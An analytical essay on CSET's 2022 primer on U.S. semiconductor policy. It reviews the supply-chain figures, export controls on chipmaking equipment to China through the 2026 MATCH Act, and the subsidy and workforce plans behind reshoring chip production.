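# "Sustaining and Growing the U.S. Semiconductor Advantage": CSET's 2022 primer on chip policy

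## The primer and its picture of the chip supply chain

*Sustaining and Growing the U.S. Semiconductor Advantage: A Primer* is a short policy brief about computer chips, or semiconductors, and U.S.-China competition over them. Owen J. Daniels and Will Hunt wrote it for policymakers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They drew on CSET's earlier work, so much of the evidence for their argument is in longer CSET reports from 2021 and 2022.

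CSET listed the primer as a new report in its newsletter at the end of June 2022. Congress had authorized subsidies for American chipmaking in the CHIPS for America Act of January 2021 but had not yet funded them. A bill with $52 billion for the subsidies was stuck between the House and the Senate, and Intel had just delayed the groundbreaking ceremony for a $20 billion factory in Ohio, partly because of uncertainty about the bill. President Biden did not sign the CHIPS and Science Act, which supplied the money, until August 9.

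Daniels and Hunt argue that the United States and its partners lead China in advanced chips because together they control many of the things needed to make them, including chip design and semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the machines used in chip factories. But the United States lacks the factories, called fabs, that turn silicon wafers into these chips, and it depends overwhelmingly on manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea for its imports of the most advanced processors. Daniels and Hunt conclude that the United States should keep China from producing leading-edge chips, using tools such as export controls (rules that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad, or require a license for it). They also conclude that it should reshore chipmaking, or bring production back home, with subsidies, lighter regulation and a larger skilled workforce.

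A group of countries shares the advantage, but the weakness is specific to the United States. Taiwan and South Korea are partners whose fabs help keep the group ahead of China, and they are also the foreign suppliers it is risky to depend on. The United States needs their cooperation to protect the lead, yet reshoring means competing with them for factories. Daniels and Hunt acknowledge that "competitive economic dynamics" among governments and firms may make shared goals hard to reach. In the introduction, they also say the present lead has promoted comparatively safe and ethical technology, but they give no evidence for this.

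### How a chip is made, and who leads at each step

*The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) is CSET's fullest account of the supply chain. A single chip often takes more than 1,000 production steps and crosses international borders 70 or more times before it reaches a customer. Khan and colleagues estimated how much value each stage adds to a finished chip and each country's share of the world market for that stage. They assigned every firm to the country of its headquarters, regardless of where its factories are. Most of the data are from 2019.

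| Stage | Share of chip value | United States | Largest other shares | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 29.8% | 47% | South Korea 19% | 5% |
| Design software | 1.5% | 96% | Japan 3% | under 1% |
| Licensed designs | 0.9% | 52% | Europe 43% | 2% |
| Fab equipment | 14.9% | 44% | Japan 29%, Europe 23% | 1% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | Japan 56%, Taiwan 16% | 4% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | South Korea 22%, Taiwan 19% | 7% |
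| Packaging equipment | 2.4% | 23% | Japan 44% | 9% |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6% | 28% | Taiwan 29% | 14% |

The United States accounts for 39 percent of the chip supply chain, its allies and partners for another 53 percent, and China for 6 percent, when market shares at each stage are weighted by that stage's value.

**Design.** Engineers specify what the chip has to do, draw up a schematic of connected electrical components, turn it into a physical layout, and verify that a chip built to that layout would work. Some companies, such as Intel, both design and make chips. "Fabless" companies design and sell chips but pay a foundry, which is a fab that works for outside customers, to make them. Nvidia is a fabless company whose manufacturers include the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. American firms had almost half of the design market in 2019, but that lead now looks less secure. ITIF's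 *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) reported that Chinese firms had made inroads in design, and CSIS's *Growing Challenges for the Semiconductor Design Industry* (February 2025) warned that the United States could not take its leadership for granted.

**Design software and licensed designs.** A modern chip has billions of components, too many to draw by hand as engineers did until the 1970s, so designers depend on electronic design automation software. They also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, known as core IP. The two markets together account for under 3 percent of a chip's value, but a designer cannot produce an advanced chip without the software. Khan and colleagues call such an item a "chokepoint," meaning that it is necessary for advanced chips and only the United States and its allies produce it.

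Attention has since turned to a related dependence on the instruction set, the language software uses to give a processor commands. In August 2026, Feith's *China Presses a Weakness in America's Tech Policy* called it a new chokepoint that policymakers had barely considered. Two instruction sets dominate mainstream computing: x86, which Intel and AMD use almost exclusively, and Arm, which any designer has historically been able to license.

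**Equipment and materials.** Firms from the United States, Japan and Europe sold 96 percent of the world's fab equipment in 2019, and Chinese firms sold 1 percent. No other high-value stage is so lopsided, which largely explains why the primer's first aim centers on equipment. But the United States has no firms that make photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light and are the most expensive and complex equipment. CSET noted in July 2022 that only the Dutch company ASML can make the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) version used for the newest chips. The older deep ultraviolet machines can still produce quite advanced chips. Japan is strongest in materials. It had more than half of the market for wafers, the thin silicon discs on which chips are built, while American firms had none.

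Fabrication starts with wafers, which a manufacturer slices from a cylinder of silicon grown in a furnace. The fab then builds each chip in layers, sometimes dozens. For each layer, a deposition tool adds a film of material, and the fab coats it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, and the light dissolves parts of the photoresist. Etching tools carve the exposed pattern into the film beneath. The fab strips off the remaining photoresist, cleans and flattens the surface, and starts on the next layer. The lower layers hold the transistors, and the upper ones hold the metal wiring that connects them.

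The industry calls each generation of this process a node and names it in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. When CSET wrote its reports, the newest node in production was 5 nm. Leading-edge logic means processor chips made at the newest node. CSET uses "legacy logic" for processors made at nodes above 16 nm, such as the cheap chips found throughout a car. Fabs also make memory, especially DRAM (dynamic random access memory), the fast working memory of computers.

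The table ranks the United States first in fabrication, with 33 percent, even though fabrication is supposed to be the American weak point, because it counts fabs by where their owners are headquartered. A fab that Intel runs in Ireland or Israel counts as American, and so does one that the memory maker Micron runs in Singapore or Taiwan. This rule matters for the overall score because fabrication supplies about 13 of the 39 points in the American share of the chain. Counting by location gives a very different result. Hunt (2022), in *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that Intel had 61 percent of its capacity outside the United States and Micron 79 percent. For the country as a whole, the industry's trade association, SIA, reported in *Winning the Chip Race* (2025) that the American share of world chipmaking capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 10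 percent by 2022. Market share and capacity are different measures, so the 33 and the 10 are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap surely comes from where the fabs are.

More recent evidence points to some recovery, though most of it is still projected. SIA, which represents companies that benefit from the subsidies, projected that U.S. capacity would triple by 2032 and that the U.S. share of world capacity would rise for the first time in four decades. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, September 2026) was still addressing how to find workers for the new fabs. ITIF judged in 2024 that China was about five years behind the leaders in high-volume production of leading-edge logic chips but had made more progress in legacy chips.

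Assembly, testing and packaging starts with a finished wafer, which holds dozens of chips in a grid. Workers and machines cut the chips apart, mount each on a frame with external connections, seal it in a protective case and test it. Khan and colleagues describe this as the stage with the lowest barriers to entry, and it is one of China's strongest. The United States still has reason to worry about it, because a chip made in Arizona but packaged in Asia is exposed to disruptions there. CSIS's *CHIPS+ and Semiconductor Packaging* traces official concern about American reliance on China and Taiwan for packaging to a supply-chain review that the Biden administration ordered in 2021.

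This kind of concentration is normal in the industry. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) counted at least 50 points in the chain where a single region held more than 65 percent of the world market. It also estimated that chips cost 35 to 65 percent less than they would if each region tried to make everything itself. Reshoring gives up some of that saving in exchange for security.

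### The capacity figures, and where they do not add up

The case that the United States is short of fabs rests largely on Hunt's January 2022 brief, which measures where the world's fab capacity was in 2021. The usual unit of capacity is wafers per month, the number of wafers that start production in a fab each month. The United States had no capacity at 5 nm, 8 percent of the world's capacity for legacy logic, and 1.4 percent for DRAM. China and Taiwan together had about 63 percent of legacy logic capacity, and Hunt argued that the United States would probably lose access to all of it in a war over Taiwan.

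Hunt qualifies the zero at 5 nm in a note saying that Intel's best chips were only about one generation behind those of TSMC and Samsung. His figures for U.S. capacity at 10 nm and below, including Intel's fabs, add up to 261,000 of about 1.41 million wafers per month, or 19 percent. But some of that capacity was not yet in commercial use, and none of it was open to fabless companies, so zero was the right number for a firm like Nvidia.

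Hunt's headline figures for 5 nm capacity, 85 percent in Taiwan and 15 percent in South Korea, are harder to defend because they don't match his own appendix. The appendix, which breaks capacity down by country and node, lists 360,000 wafers per month for Taiwan at 4–5 nm out of a world total of 538,875, or 67 percent. South Korea has 31 percent and Europe 2 percent. The legacy logic and DRAM figures match the appendix to within about a percentage point. The mismatch for flash memory, which keeps its data when the power is off, is smaller than the one for 5 nm. Hunt gives South Korea 33 percent of world capacity, while his appendix lists 1,469,250 of 5,417,625 wafers per month, or 27 percent.

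Hunt's notes do not explain the gap at 5 nm. There are a few candidates:

- *Wafer size.* The appendix converts everything to the equivalent in 200 mm wafers, but all leading-edge logic uses 300 mm wafers. The conversion multiplies every 5 nm figure by the same 2.25 and leaves the shares alone.
- *Research capacity.* The European entry belongs to IMEC, a research group that does not sell chips. Leaving it out raises Taiwan's share only to 68 percent.
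- *Capacity open to outside customers.* Hunt labels the 85 percent figure "logic foundry", and Samsung makes chips for itself as well as for others. To reach 85 percent, though, he would have had to exclude about 105,000 of South Korea's 168,750 wafers per month, or 62 percent. He mentions no such step.
- *A looser definition of the leading edge.* Counting everything at 7 nm and below, without Intel and IMEC, gives Taiwan 731,250 of 900,000 wafers per month, or 81 percent. This comes closest, but it is still not 85, and it is not what the label says.

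The discrepancy may also be a revision error. An earlier file of CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* now contains only a notice directing readers to an updated report, so someone may have changed one number and not the other, though this is a guess. Until someone explains the 85 percent, 67 percent is the better figure for 4–5 nm capacity because it at least follows from published data.

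The United States has no commercial 5 nm capacity on either count, but the correction lowers the estimated loss from a disruption in Taiwan. Hunt rates the risk of such a disruption, from invasion or earthquake, as much higher than in South Korea. Losing Taiwan's fabs would still be a disaster, but it would take away two-thirds of the world's 5 nm capacity rather than 85%, and the remaining South Korean capacity would be twice what the 85–15 split implies. The primer's introduction is easier to defend because it describes dependence on Taiwan and South Korea together, without giving a percentage.

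### Reception

There are few traceable responses to the primer. The month it appeared, Anna Kramer and Max A. Cherney cited it in a Protocol article about chip companies' difficulty in hiring. According to CSET (2022), the article used an estimate that new American fabs could create as many as 27,000 jobs. That estimate may not be original to the primer. An earlier brief, *Reshoring Chipmaking Capacity Requires High-Skilled Foreign Talent* (Hunt, 2022), estimated the workforce that subsidized fabs would need.

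An opinion article in The Wall Street Journal later cited the primer while discussing the task facing the House of Representatives' newly formed committee on China. CSET recorded the article under the heading *A Domestic Agenda for the House Select China Committee*. The article also cited *No Permits, No Fabs*, a CSET report by John VerWey on the regulations that slow fab construction, which suggests that the reshoring half of the primer's argument was the part that appealed.

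The reports behind the primer received most of the attention. CSET recorded that writers at the New York Times, Politico and The Wire China cited Hunt's workforce brief when Congress passed the funding law in the summer of 2022. The Wall Street Journal mentioned his January brief on dividing the subsidies, according to CSET's list of press mentions. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) drew on CSET's account of the supply chain, citing the 2021 report by Khan, Mann and Peterson.

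## The first aim: keeping chipmaking equipment from China

CSET's primer compresses its first aim into one sentence: protecting the American advantage in equipment "entails preventing China from producing leading-edge chips." Toolmakers might find this a strange kind of protection, since China was by then their largest market. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A fab cannot make advanced chips without certain specialized machines.
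2. A handful of firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the production of those machines.
3. China cannot build replacements soon, even with heavy subsidies.
4. If the three countries jointly refuse to sell the machines, and check what Chinese buyers do with the equipment they can still get ("end-use monitoring"), China cannot reach the leading edge.

The primer names two manufacturers that China is backing: SMIC, the country's largest foundry, and YMTC, which makes flash memory. Three earlier CSET reports give the detailed case for each step.

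### Which machines matter

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, identified two kinds of lithography machine as China's most important chokepoints. One is the EUV scanner, which a fab needs to mass-produce chips at 5 nm. The other is the argon fluoride (ArF) immersion scanner, the most capable type of deep ultraviolet machine, which prints through a film of water and is made by Dutch and Japanese firms. Only these two kinds of machine can mass-produce chips at 28 nm or below.

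Khan favored controlling lithography equipment because each machine suits a particular range of nodes. A government can block a chosen node by controlling the scanners for it, and leave most other equipment alone. A fab that cannot buy the scanner has no use for the etching and deposition tools that would work alongside it. If the Netherlands refused to join, Khan proposed controlling other machines instead, such as advanced etching and inspection tools. He expected this to work for less time because Chinese firms had better prospects of developing those tools.

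He also saw a case for controlling all the equipment at once. The United States would then give up some of its own firms' sales while asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up some of theirs. China would have to replace many kinds of machines in parallel, whereas it could otherwise spend billions on lithography alone.

Any such control needs a cutoff. Khan estimated what four different ones would do:

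| Control covers tools for | Main machines involved | Cost of chips outside the cutoff, relative to 5 nm | Chinese equipment market affected (2021 projection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | ArF immersion scanners (the usual choice) | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
| 28 nm and below | ArF immersion scanners (essential) | 13 times | $7.5 billion |
| 16 nm and below | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $1.1 billion |
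| 5 nm and below | EUV scanners | under 2 times | $0 |

Khan projected that Chinese fabs would spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021, of which a cutoff at 16 nm would affect about 8 percent and a cutoff at 28 nm about 57 percent. He favored one of these two cutoffs. A cutoff at 5 nm would cost toolmakers nothing but have little effect, because China had no fabs that advanced.

The claim that China cannot soon replace these machines was fairly well supported in 2021. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the main Chinese lithography firm, had reportedly built a 90 nm machine and was planning an immersion scanner for 28 nm, but no fab used its tools for mass production. Khan expected the new scanner to process wafers less than a third as fast as its foreign rivals. He thought China was at least a decade away from a commercial EUV machine.

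CSET's *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from March 2021, was a little more cautious and listed five "accelerants" that could help China catch up: imported components, subsidies, copied designs, know-how from returning engineers, and close work with fabs. It recommended controls on components, such as the light sources and optics inside a scanner, as well as on finished machines. The work with fabs matters most for the later argument. A new tool needs years of testing and feedback from a buyer, and Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find buyers willing to do this, presumably because fabs could get proven foreign machines.

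### Why American controls alone are weak

The United States makes neither kind of scanner, so it cannot deny them to China without Dutch and Japanese help. Where American firms make a tool, a foreign competitor may sell an equivalent, and a unilateral ban then only shifts the sale to that competitor. Khan argued that even case-by-case licensing hurts American firms, because customers who fear delays or refusals switch suppliers early.

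The existing forum for coordinating export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia. Khan wanted a smaller group of chip-producing countries. To bring them in, he suggested giving affected firms research funding equal to their lost gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of the goods).

*Preserving the Chokepoints* (CSET, May 2022), by Andre Barbe and Will Hunt, describes another way chipmaking equipment could reach China, through American toolmakers' factories abroad. Applied Materials, the largest of these firms, did about half of its manufacturing in Singapore. The overseas share of its floor space rose from 13 percent in 2005 to 40 percent in 2020. At KLA, another of the three largest, it rose from zero to 67 percent. Export controls had not caused this shift; the firms cited foreign acquisitions, skilled workers and closeness to customers. Most of the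 world's equipment exports still came from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. But all three of the largest American firms had told investors that they could supply blacklisted Chinese chipmakers from their overseas factories if they had to.

Washington can close that gap with the foreign-produced direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Barbe and Hunt accepted that this works in the short run, but over time it gives companies a reason to remove American technology from their products. They recommended that the United States avoid unilateral equipment controls altogether.

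There is now better evidence for the concern about offshoring. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, written in late 2024, Gregory Allen compared the big three's equipment sales to China with exports of such equipment from the United States. In 2016 sales were 1.1 times exports, so nearly all of the machines could have shipped from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so roughly two-thirds shipped from elsewhere. Most of the change came after 2020, and industry sources told Allen that much of it began as a legal way to avoid the controls.

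### The October 2022 rules and the allied response

The U.S. government had used the EUV chokepoint before CSET published any of these reports. Allen cites Reuters reporting that American officials persuaded the Dutch government in July 2019 to cancel the license for exporting EUV equipment to SMIC. In December 2020 the Commerce Department added SMIC to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that American firms need a license to supply. Barbe and Hunt considered this a limited control, because the department would refuse only items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. The control did not cover machines that work equally well at 28 nm and 7 nm.

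The Commerce Department went much further on October 7, 2022, just over three months after the primer came out. CSIS (2025) called the new rules a reversal of nearly 30 years of trade policy. It said they aimed to cut China off from advanced chips for AI and supercomputing, American software for designing high-end chips, and American chipmaking machines that had no foreign equivalent. Some of the equipment controls covered all of China, not just listed companies. The department also restricted how Americans could help advanced Chinese fabs, and made it much harder for Chinese toolmakers to get American components and technical advice, most of which had been legal to supply until then.

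The component controls were close to what CSET had recommended in 2021, but the United States departed from CSET's advice by acting first and alone. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, had also urged tighter controls on equipment and components that September, but "with allies." The Netherlands and Japan later followed, with a Dutch licensing rule that took effect in September 2023 and an overhaul of Japan's policy, though neither country's controls fully matched the American ones. In October 2023, the United States widened its rules to cover more chips and equipment.

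The eleven months between the American and Dutch rules gave Chinese fabs ample time to buy equipment. The big three's sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, and ASML's sales also grew faster in China than elsewhere. Allen thinks stockpiling is the most likely explanation. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, both said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, which suggests that many machines had not yet been installed. A stockpile delays the effect of any control, possibly by years.

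End-use checks have a similar weakness. Khan thought Chinese buyers were unlikely to secretly move a machine from an old fab to an advanced one, because these machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's help to install. That seems right about moves between sites, but it is less reassuring about a company like SMIC, which makes both old and advanced chips. Allen believes Chinese firms are probably trying to use uncontrolled tools in their advanced lines. Khan proposed the severe remedy of refusing licenses to any firm that owns a fab at 16 nm or below until it sells that fab, or else requiring inspections.

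### Do the controls backfire?

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (November 2024), argued that the controls were hurting the industry they were meant to protect. They said Chinese fabs had come to see American suppliers as unreliable and were replacing them with Chinese, Japanese or European ones, a process they call "design-out." American toolmakers then lose revenue and have less to spend on research, while their Chinese rivals gain customers. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the work, so its estimates of harm should be treated with care. The funding is not a reason to dismiss the mechanism, which Barbe and Hunt had warned about two years earlier. Much as Barbe and Hunt did, the paper recommends fewer unilateral controls and more incentives for allies to join.

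Allen, who also works at CSIS and had funding from the RAND Corporation, disagrees about how much the controls changed. China was already trying to replace foreign equipment, and its 2015 industrial roadmap called for a Chinese immersion scanner before 2025 and an EUV machine before 2030. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. In 2023 Chinese firms supplied only 3.2 percent of the world's equipment by value and 9.6 percent of what customers in China bought (the research firm Bernstein puts the second figure closer to 15 percent). Nearly all of this equipment was for making legacy chips.

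He is persuasive about China's intentions, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The sample of eight leaves out Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which are working on lithography but do not publish the data. Stockpiling also distorts the market share. When Chinese fabs buy years' worth of foreign machines in advance, Chinese toolmakers' share of purchases looks small, and it will jump when the stockpiling stops even if their tools have not improved.

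Allen also argues that if the United States sold nuclear submarines to China, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards, so the sales would not preserve an American lead. But fabs, unlike navies, are commercial buyers, and the 2021 CSET report found that Chinese toolmakers had trouble getting them to try domestic machines. Foreign sales were therefore holding back China's toolmaking industry, at least a little.

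In 2019 the Chinese chipmaker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time, and YMTC formed several new partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time. Allen uses the case to show that fear of future controls was enough to prompt the campaign, which is fair, but that fear came from American controls on other Chinese companies. In CSET's terms, the controls restricted components and know-how but also gave Chinese toolmakers the willing customers they had lacked.

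The lost-revenue half of the objection is less convincing. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, told analysts in July 2024 that the company bases its forecasts on world demand for wafers, and that it "doesn't matter" which country makes them. If so, other customers would buy most of the machines that China cannot. Khan predicted the same thing in 2021, provided that all the producing countries act together. When they don't, a foreign competitor can make the sale instead, and the American firm loses the revenue.

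### What Chinese fabs can make in 2026

SMIC is China's only foundry with 7 nm-class production, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. It makes Huawei's flagship Kirin 9030 processor with N+3, its current version of that process. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reported that a teardown found SMIC had continued to pack transistors more densely, but that the chip was significantly less efficient than foreign chips.

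This is about where Khan expected China to get stuck. He wrote in 2021 that the loss of EUV limited Chinese fabs to 7 nm. SMIC was then making small volumes at 14 nm, three generations behind the 5 nm leading edge. The leading edge has since moved to 2 nm, and TechNode reported in 2026 that TSMC's monthly capacity at that node would reach 100,000 wafers. 7 nm is again three generations behind (5, 3, 2). Node names are loose labels, so the count is rough, but SMIC seems to have kept pace without catching up.

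Production volume may be the tighter limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argued that scarce manufacturing capacity constrains Chinese AI chips more immediately than design skill does. SMIC ran its fabs at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, so it cannot produce much more without more machines. But the shortage is also bringing SMIC money that it can spend on Chinese tools. Its revenue that quarter passed $3 billion for the first time, up 36 percent in a year, and James attributes this partly to the captive market that American sanctions created.

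So have the controls delayed China or sped it up? SMIC's revenue cannot answer this, because it includes all the older chips that SMIC makes. These would be more useful:

- *Yield and output at 7 nm.* Without EUV, a fab has to expose some layers several times, which adds cost and chances for error. A rising share of working chips per wafer, and more wafers per month, would show that SMIC is getting around the missing machine. Flat numbers would point to delay.
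- *A Chinese immersion scanner in mass production.* A prototype proves little, since a commercial machine can take years more. What matters is whether a fab relies on it every day, and how many wafers it processes.
- *Progress by type of tool.* If controls speed China up, Chinese toolmakers should beat their earlier trend by most in the machines that foreign governments restrict. If progress is just as fast in unrestricted machines, subsidies and demand are the better explanation.

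China might build its own tools sooner than it otherwise would and still make worse chips for a decade. The primer's aim is about the chips, so by that standard this outcome would count as a success for that decade.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to the allies' equipment. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch already restrict some deep ultraviolet models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The bill would cover more deep ultraviolet models and tighten the rules on servicing machines already in China.

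Servicing could matter more than new sales. Khan speculated in 2021 that without foreign repairs and parts, Chinese fabs might eventually fail to maintain even their 14 nm or 28 nm capacity. Unlike a sales ban, a servicing ban would also affect equipment China has already stockpiled. ASML has a lot to lose, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China and earns more than a quarter of its worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines. Dassen now says the bill would push China to build competing tools faster. He may well be right, but ASML would have reason to say this even if it were false.

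The bill also tests how far Washington can push the allies it needs. Khan thought extraterritorial controls should be a last resort, partly because they impose on allies, but he noted that threatening them could help in bargaining. So far the threat has mostly united the Dutch against the bill. Members of parliament warned Congress that it could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026), and in early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a direct appeal to Congress. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, complained that the United States still lets some advanced AI chips go to China while demanding more from its allies. Ma reports in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) that Sjoerdsma is working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop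 the bill. If it passes, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

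## The second aim: bringing chipmaking back to the United States

Export controls limit what China can make, but they don't change where the United States gets its own chips. To bring chipmaking back, CSET's primer recommends subsidies for domestic and allied firms, covering leading-edge logic, leading-edge memory and legacy logic, in that order. Hunt's January 2022 brief gives the numbers behind this order. Hunt expected Congress to provide $39 billion for manufacturing. The Senate's bill reserved $2 billion of this for older chips, so he worked out how to divide the other $37 billion.

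| Type of chip | Subsidy | What it would buy | U.S. demand covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | At least $23 billion | Four fabs, two at 3 nm and two at 2 nm | All, through about 2027 |
| DRAM | $5–10 billion | One fab making 100,000 wafers per month | Critical uses |
| Legacy logic | $4–9 billion | Two to five fabs | Critical uses |

Only the logic figure comes from a proper model. For DRAM, Hunt started from an industry estimate for flash memory that implied a subsidy of about $4 billion, then raised that figure because DRAM needs more sophisticated equipment. The legacy figure is what remains of the $37 billion.

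He ranked chips by how much of their supply goes to sensitive uses, how little of it the United States makes, and how much of it comes from places where a disruption is likely. Where chips are made affects the ranking most. Sensitive uses account for about 45 percent of revenue from sensors and discretes (simple chips with a single function), compared with 25 percent for logic chips, but sensors and discretes rank low because the United States can make them itself or buy them from Japan or Europe.

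Hunt also thought that delay would hurt the United States most at the leading edge. He expected the subsidy needed for one leading-edge fab to rise from $3–5 billion to more than $10 billion within ten years. Leading-edge fabs also eventually become legacy fabs. Some of the capacity in short supply in 2021 dated from two decades earlier, when it made chips for the best computers of the time.

### Working out the $23 billion

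The logic calculation goes like this:

1. TSMC had added about 250,000 wafers per month of leading-edge capacity in four years, half at 7 nm and half at 5 nm. Hunt assumed that TSMC makes half of the world's leading-edge chips, so the world needs about 250,000 wafers per month of new capacity for each generation.
2. Demand grows by 5 percent a year, to 276,000 wafers in 2023 and 303,000 in 2025.
3. The United States consumes a quarter of this, or 69,000 wafers in 2023 and 76,000 in 2025.
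4. A fab makes 35,000 wafers per month, so the country needs 2.0 fabs at 3 nm and 2.2 at 2 nm.
5. Each fab needs a subsidy of $5 billion in 2023 and $6 billion in 2025. That makes $10 billion plus $13 billion.

These fabs would meet demand for only two generations of chips. Hunt estimated that covering the next generation, which he expected in 2028, would take about another $20 billion.

The first step looks wrong, because Taiwan has well over half of the world's 5 nm capacity in Hunt's own data. But the starting figure of 250,000 is about right, because the same data put world capacity at 4–5 nm at about 240,000 wafers per month, after conversion to the 300 mm wafers that these fabs use.

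The construction costs also contain an error. Hunt says that a fab's cost grows by 10 percent a year, but his table has it rising from $24 billion in 2023 to $32 billion in 2025, which is more than 15 percent a year. At 10 percent it would be about $29 billion. The error has little effect on the subsidy estimate. The subsidy for a fab starts at $4 billion in 2021, and four years of 10 percent growth takes it to $5.9 billion, which rounds to the $6 billion he uses. If $32 billion were right and the subsidy stayed at a fifth of the cost, the 2025 bill would be about $14 billion instead of $13 billion.

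The 5 percent growth rate is the weakest assumption. Hunt took it from the revenue of the whole chip industry, which grew 5.4 percent in 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that world chip sales in March 2026 were 79.2 percent higher than a year earlier. Some of that increase came from higher prices, so the number of wafers must have grown much less, but 5 percent now looks far too low for AI processors. If leading-edge demand had grown by 15 percent a year from 2021, the same arithmetic would give about $30 billion for the four years, leaving perhaps $7 billion for DRAM and legacy chips together.

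### Dividing four fabs among three companies

One company's fab cannot quickly start making another company's chips, so Hunt divided the four logic fabs according to whose chips Americans buy. He counted 265 million devices sold in the United States each year: 105 million smartphones, 40 million tablets, and 120 million personal computers, game consoles and servers. He attributed 55 percent of the chips to TSMC, 25 percent to Intel and 20 percent to Samsung, so he allocated two fabs to TSMC and one each to Intel and Samsung. Hunt considered giving Intel two and TSMC one, but the United States would then depend on Taiwan for half of its TSMC chips.

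The count has two small gaps, neither of which would change the split. The figures in Hunt's notes for computers, consoles and servers add up to 109 million, not 120 million, and he left out 35 million phones because he could not tell who made their chips.

A bigger problem is that the table counts devices. A server counts the same as a tablet, though its processors use much more silicon. The table also omits AI accelerators such as Nvidia's, which TSMC makes. A count of wafers would presumably give less weight to Samsung, whose chips in this table all go into phones and tablets. It would also track AI demand, which is now important enough to change construction schedules.

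### Permits and workers

CSET's *No Permits, No Fabs* found that the United States builds fewer fabs than the rest of the world and builds them more slowly, partly because of long permit reviews. A fab needs a large, seismically quiet site with reliable water and power, and federal, state and local rules govern much of what it needs. In 2024 Congress exempted some subsidized chip projects from federal environmental and historic preservation reviews.

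Despite the exemption, Micron still needed a review for its site in Clay, New York, because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands. The company has moved the opening of its first fab there from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal comments on the environmental plans reportedly contributed to an earlier delay, but the county government blamed this one on shortages of labor and supplies.

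Hunt estimated that people from abroad would have to fill at least 3,500 of the 27,000 jobs at eight new fabs. He applied the share of noncitizens in each of the industry's occupations to the expected growth in jobs. He considered the result too low because new fabs would need an unusually large number of experienced engineers, and much of what those engineers know is hard to learn except on the job. He proposed a capped number of visas for experienced chip workers from Taiwan and South Korea.

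Congress dropped an immigration provision from the 2022 law before passing it. Reason's *America Needs More Foreign STEM Talent To Produce Semiconductors* argued just before the signing that the law would not fix the shortage of foreign talent. CNAS (2025) was still asking Congress for a "Chipmaker's Visa", and Karsten and Koslosky call the reforms so far "piecemeal".

The first labor shortage came before the fabs were ready to run. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Phoenix fab from 2024 to 2025, saying it could not find enough people to install the equipment. Hunt's estimate did not include these workers, only those who operate fabs. When TSMC tried to bring workers from Taiwan, Arizona's construction unions objected. A special visa would not have settled the dispute, which lasted until the two sides reached an agreement in December.

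Technicians may be easier to find than engineers. More than 900 people completed a ten-day course that Arizona community colleges created with Intel and TSMC, and many of the graduates surveyed were still looking for work as employers slowed their hiring. Industry participants at a 2025 CSET roundtable were more worried about finding people with advanced degrees, which is consistent with Hunt's view that finding engineers would be the main difficulty.

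### Where the money went

The Commerce Department made its first final award in September 2024, two years after Biden signed the law. By the end of January 2025 it had awarded $30.7 billion to 19 companies. The division by type of chip looks a lot like Hunt's plan:

| Type of chip | Share of Hunt's $37 billion | Share of the $30.7 billion awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic | 62% | 59% |
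| Leading-edge memory | 14–27% | 20% |
| Legacy | 11–24% | 10% |

Hunt later worked as a special advisor for policy in the department's CHIPS office, under an agreement with CSET. The resemblance does not show that he shaped the awards, because only a few companies can make leading-edge logic, and any plan that prioritized it would have given those companies most of the money.

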